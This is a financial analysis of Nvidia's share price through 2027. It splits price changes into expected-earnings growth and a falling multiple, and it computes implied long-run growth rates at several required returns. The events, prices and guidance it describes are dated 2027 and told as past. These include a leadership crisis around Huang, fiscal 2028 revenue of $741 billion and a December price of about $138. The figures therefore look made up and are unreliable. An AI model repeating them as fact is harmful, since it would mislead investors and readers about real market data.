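A share price equals earnings per share times the earnings multiple. If earnings per share rise 50% and the multiple falls 50%, the price falls 25%, because 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Published price-to-earnings multiples for Nvidia differ widely because they use different years' earnings. In late August, Yahoo Finance put the forward multiple at 24 and Wedbush put it at about 22. In early October, with the shares at a record high, 金融界 gave a multiple of 17, based on profits over the next 12 months, which included most of the fast growth Nvidia expected in 2027.

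The table therefore uses expected earnings per share for 2027 throughout. The March figure is analysts' average estimate. The later figures start from Nvidia's fiscal 2028 guidance at each date and apply the margin, expense and tax assumptions behind the earlier estimate of $16.60 a share.

| Date | Share price | Expected 2027 earnings per share | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | $183.22 | $10.69 | 17.1 |
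| 5 October | $238.90 | $15.50 | 15.4 |
| 12 November | $166.19 | $15.50 | 10.7 |
| 4 December | about $138.75 | $16.60 | 8.4 |

Between 16 March and 12 November, Nvidia's expected earnings rose by 45% and its price-to-earnings multiple fell by 37%, so the share price fell by 9%. The November price would have been about $266 if only expected earnings had changed, and about $115 if only the multiple had changed.

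These earnings exclude gains on Nvidia's stakes in other companies, which count toward net income. For the quarter to July, Axios reported net income of $59.7 billion, while TechSpot (2026) reported $53.95 billion. The lower figure matches Nvidia's adjusted earnings of $2.22 a share, so most of the $5.75 billion difference probably came from investment gains.

If Nvidia made gains at that rate throughout 2027, they would add almost $1 a share to earnings. Expected earnings would then seem to have risen by 54% between March and November instead of 45%, and the November multiple would be 10.1 instead of 10.7. The shares would look cheaper only because of gains that depend on the value of AI companies and could turn into losses if the AI boom ended.

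### What growth does the price imply?

A simple formula gives the profit growth after fiscal 2028 that would justify Nvidia's share price. If investors require a return of *r* a year, Nvidia eventually pays all its profits to shareholders, and profits grow at a constant rate *g* forever after fiscal 2028, the share price is *E* / (*r* − *g*), where *E* is earnings per share in fiscal 2028. Rearranging gives *g* = *r* − *E* / price.

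On 4 December, earnings of $16.60 per share were 12% of the share price. With a required return of 10%, the implied growth rate is −2% a year, so the price was consistent with profits that shrink forever. The next table repeats the calculation for other dates and required returns.

| Required return | 16 March | 5 October | 12 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.2% | 1.5% | −1.3% | −4.0% |
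| 10% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 0.7% | −2.0% |
| 12% | 6.2% | 5.5% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

The growth rate implied by Nvidia's share price on any one date is uncertain because nobody knows exactly what return investors require. The change between dates is more reliable. If the required return stayed the same, implied growth fell by about 5.5 percentage points from 5 October to 4 December. If investors instead required a higher return because Nvidia had become riskier, the same fall in price would reflect a smaller cut to their growth forecasts.

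The result also depends on how much of the profit reaches shareholders. Nvidia invests some of its cash in AI laboratories and may have to pay out on some of its guarantees. If these uses took 20% of its profits and earned nothing, the growth rate implied on 4 December would be 0.4%, assuming a required return of 10%.

Profits in a cyclical industry rarely shrink by a steady 2% a year. If they instead fall once, in fiscal 2029, and then grow by 3% a year, the 4 December price implies a fall of 43%, from $16.60 a share to about $9.50, at a required return of 10%. If margins and operating expenses did not change, revenue would drop from $741 billion to about $456 billion, the revenue analysts expected for 2027 when Huang gave his forecast. On the same assumptions, the 5 October price implied that profits would rise by 12% in fiscal 2029.

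### Why is the multiple so low?

Nvidia's multiple was modest even before the leadership crisis because investors doubted that profits would last beyond 2027. In August, when Huang's position was secure and Nvidia had just forecast 70% growth, Matt Bryson of Wedbush noted that the multiple was about 22, far below the roughly 40 of the last long expansion in data centers. Investors tend to pay low multiples for companies whose profits may be near a peak.

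Some investors may also doubt that Nvidia will meet its guidance for fiscal 2028, but this can't be the whole explanation. At October's multiple of 15.4, the December price corresponds to earnings of $9 a share in 2027, less than the nearly $9.60 that Nvidia is on course to earn in fiscal 2027. For doubt alone to explain the price, investors would have to expect profits to fall next year, even though Nvidia says that customers want more than it can supply.

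Leadership and political risk best explains the timing of the latest fall. The multiple dropped from 15.4 to 8.4 in two months, even though Nvidia raised its guidance during that time. The jump on Huang's reinstatement and the fall after the reported filing delay also show that investors were reacting to news about Nvidia's management.

But the discount is too large for this to be the only cause. The shares would cost about $256 at October's multiple of the current earnings estimate. That would value the company at $2.8 trillion more than the December price does, a difference equal to about seven years of profits at the fiscal 2028 level. A fine, a correction to the accounts or even the loss of a chief executive would be unlikely to cost that much by itself. Investors probably also became more worried about AI spending over the same two months, as the October fall in neocloud shares suggests.

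Nvidia's size limits its growth as well. To increase revenue by another 50% after fiscal 2028, it would need about $370 billion of new sales, almost as much as its entire revenue in fiscal 2027. Investors therefore have good reason to expect slower growth and pay a lower multiple. But size explains little of the fall since October, because Nvidia's multiple fell even as its market value shrank by more than 40%. If size alone were holding the shares back, a smaller market value should have made them more attractive.

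Finally, the shares may be too cheap. Moore noted in August that Nvidia's multiple was below those of comparable companies. Analysts' average price target that month was $317, more than twice the December price. Those targets predate the leadership crisis, and analysts' targets for Nvidia tend to be high. Still, the December price would be a bargain if profits merely stayed at the fiscal 2028 level of $16.60 a share, because they would add up to the purchase price in a little over eight years.

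If the shares are undervalued, Nvidia's buybacks will do more for the shareholders who keep theirs. Spending $150 billion at the 5 October price would have bought back about 2.6% of the company, compared with 4.5% at the 4 December price. But if profits fall after 2027, Nvidia will have spent cash on its own shares shortly before needing it for supply commitments and guarantees.
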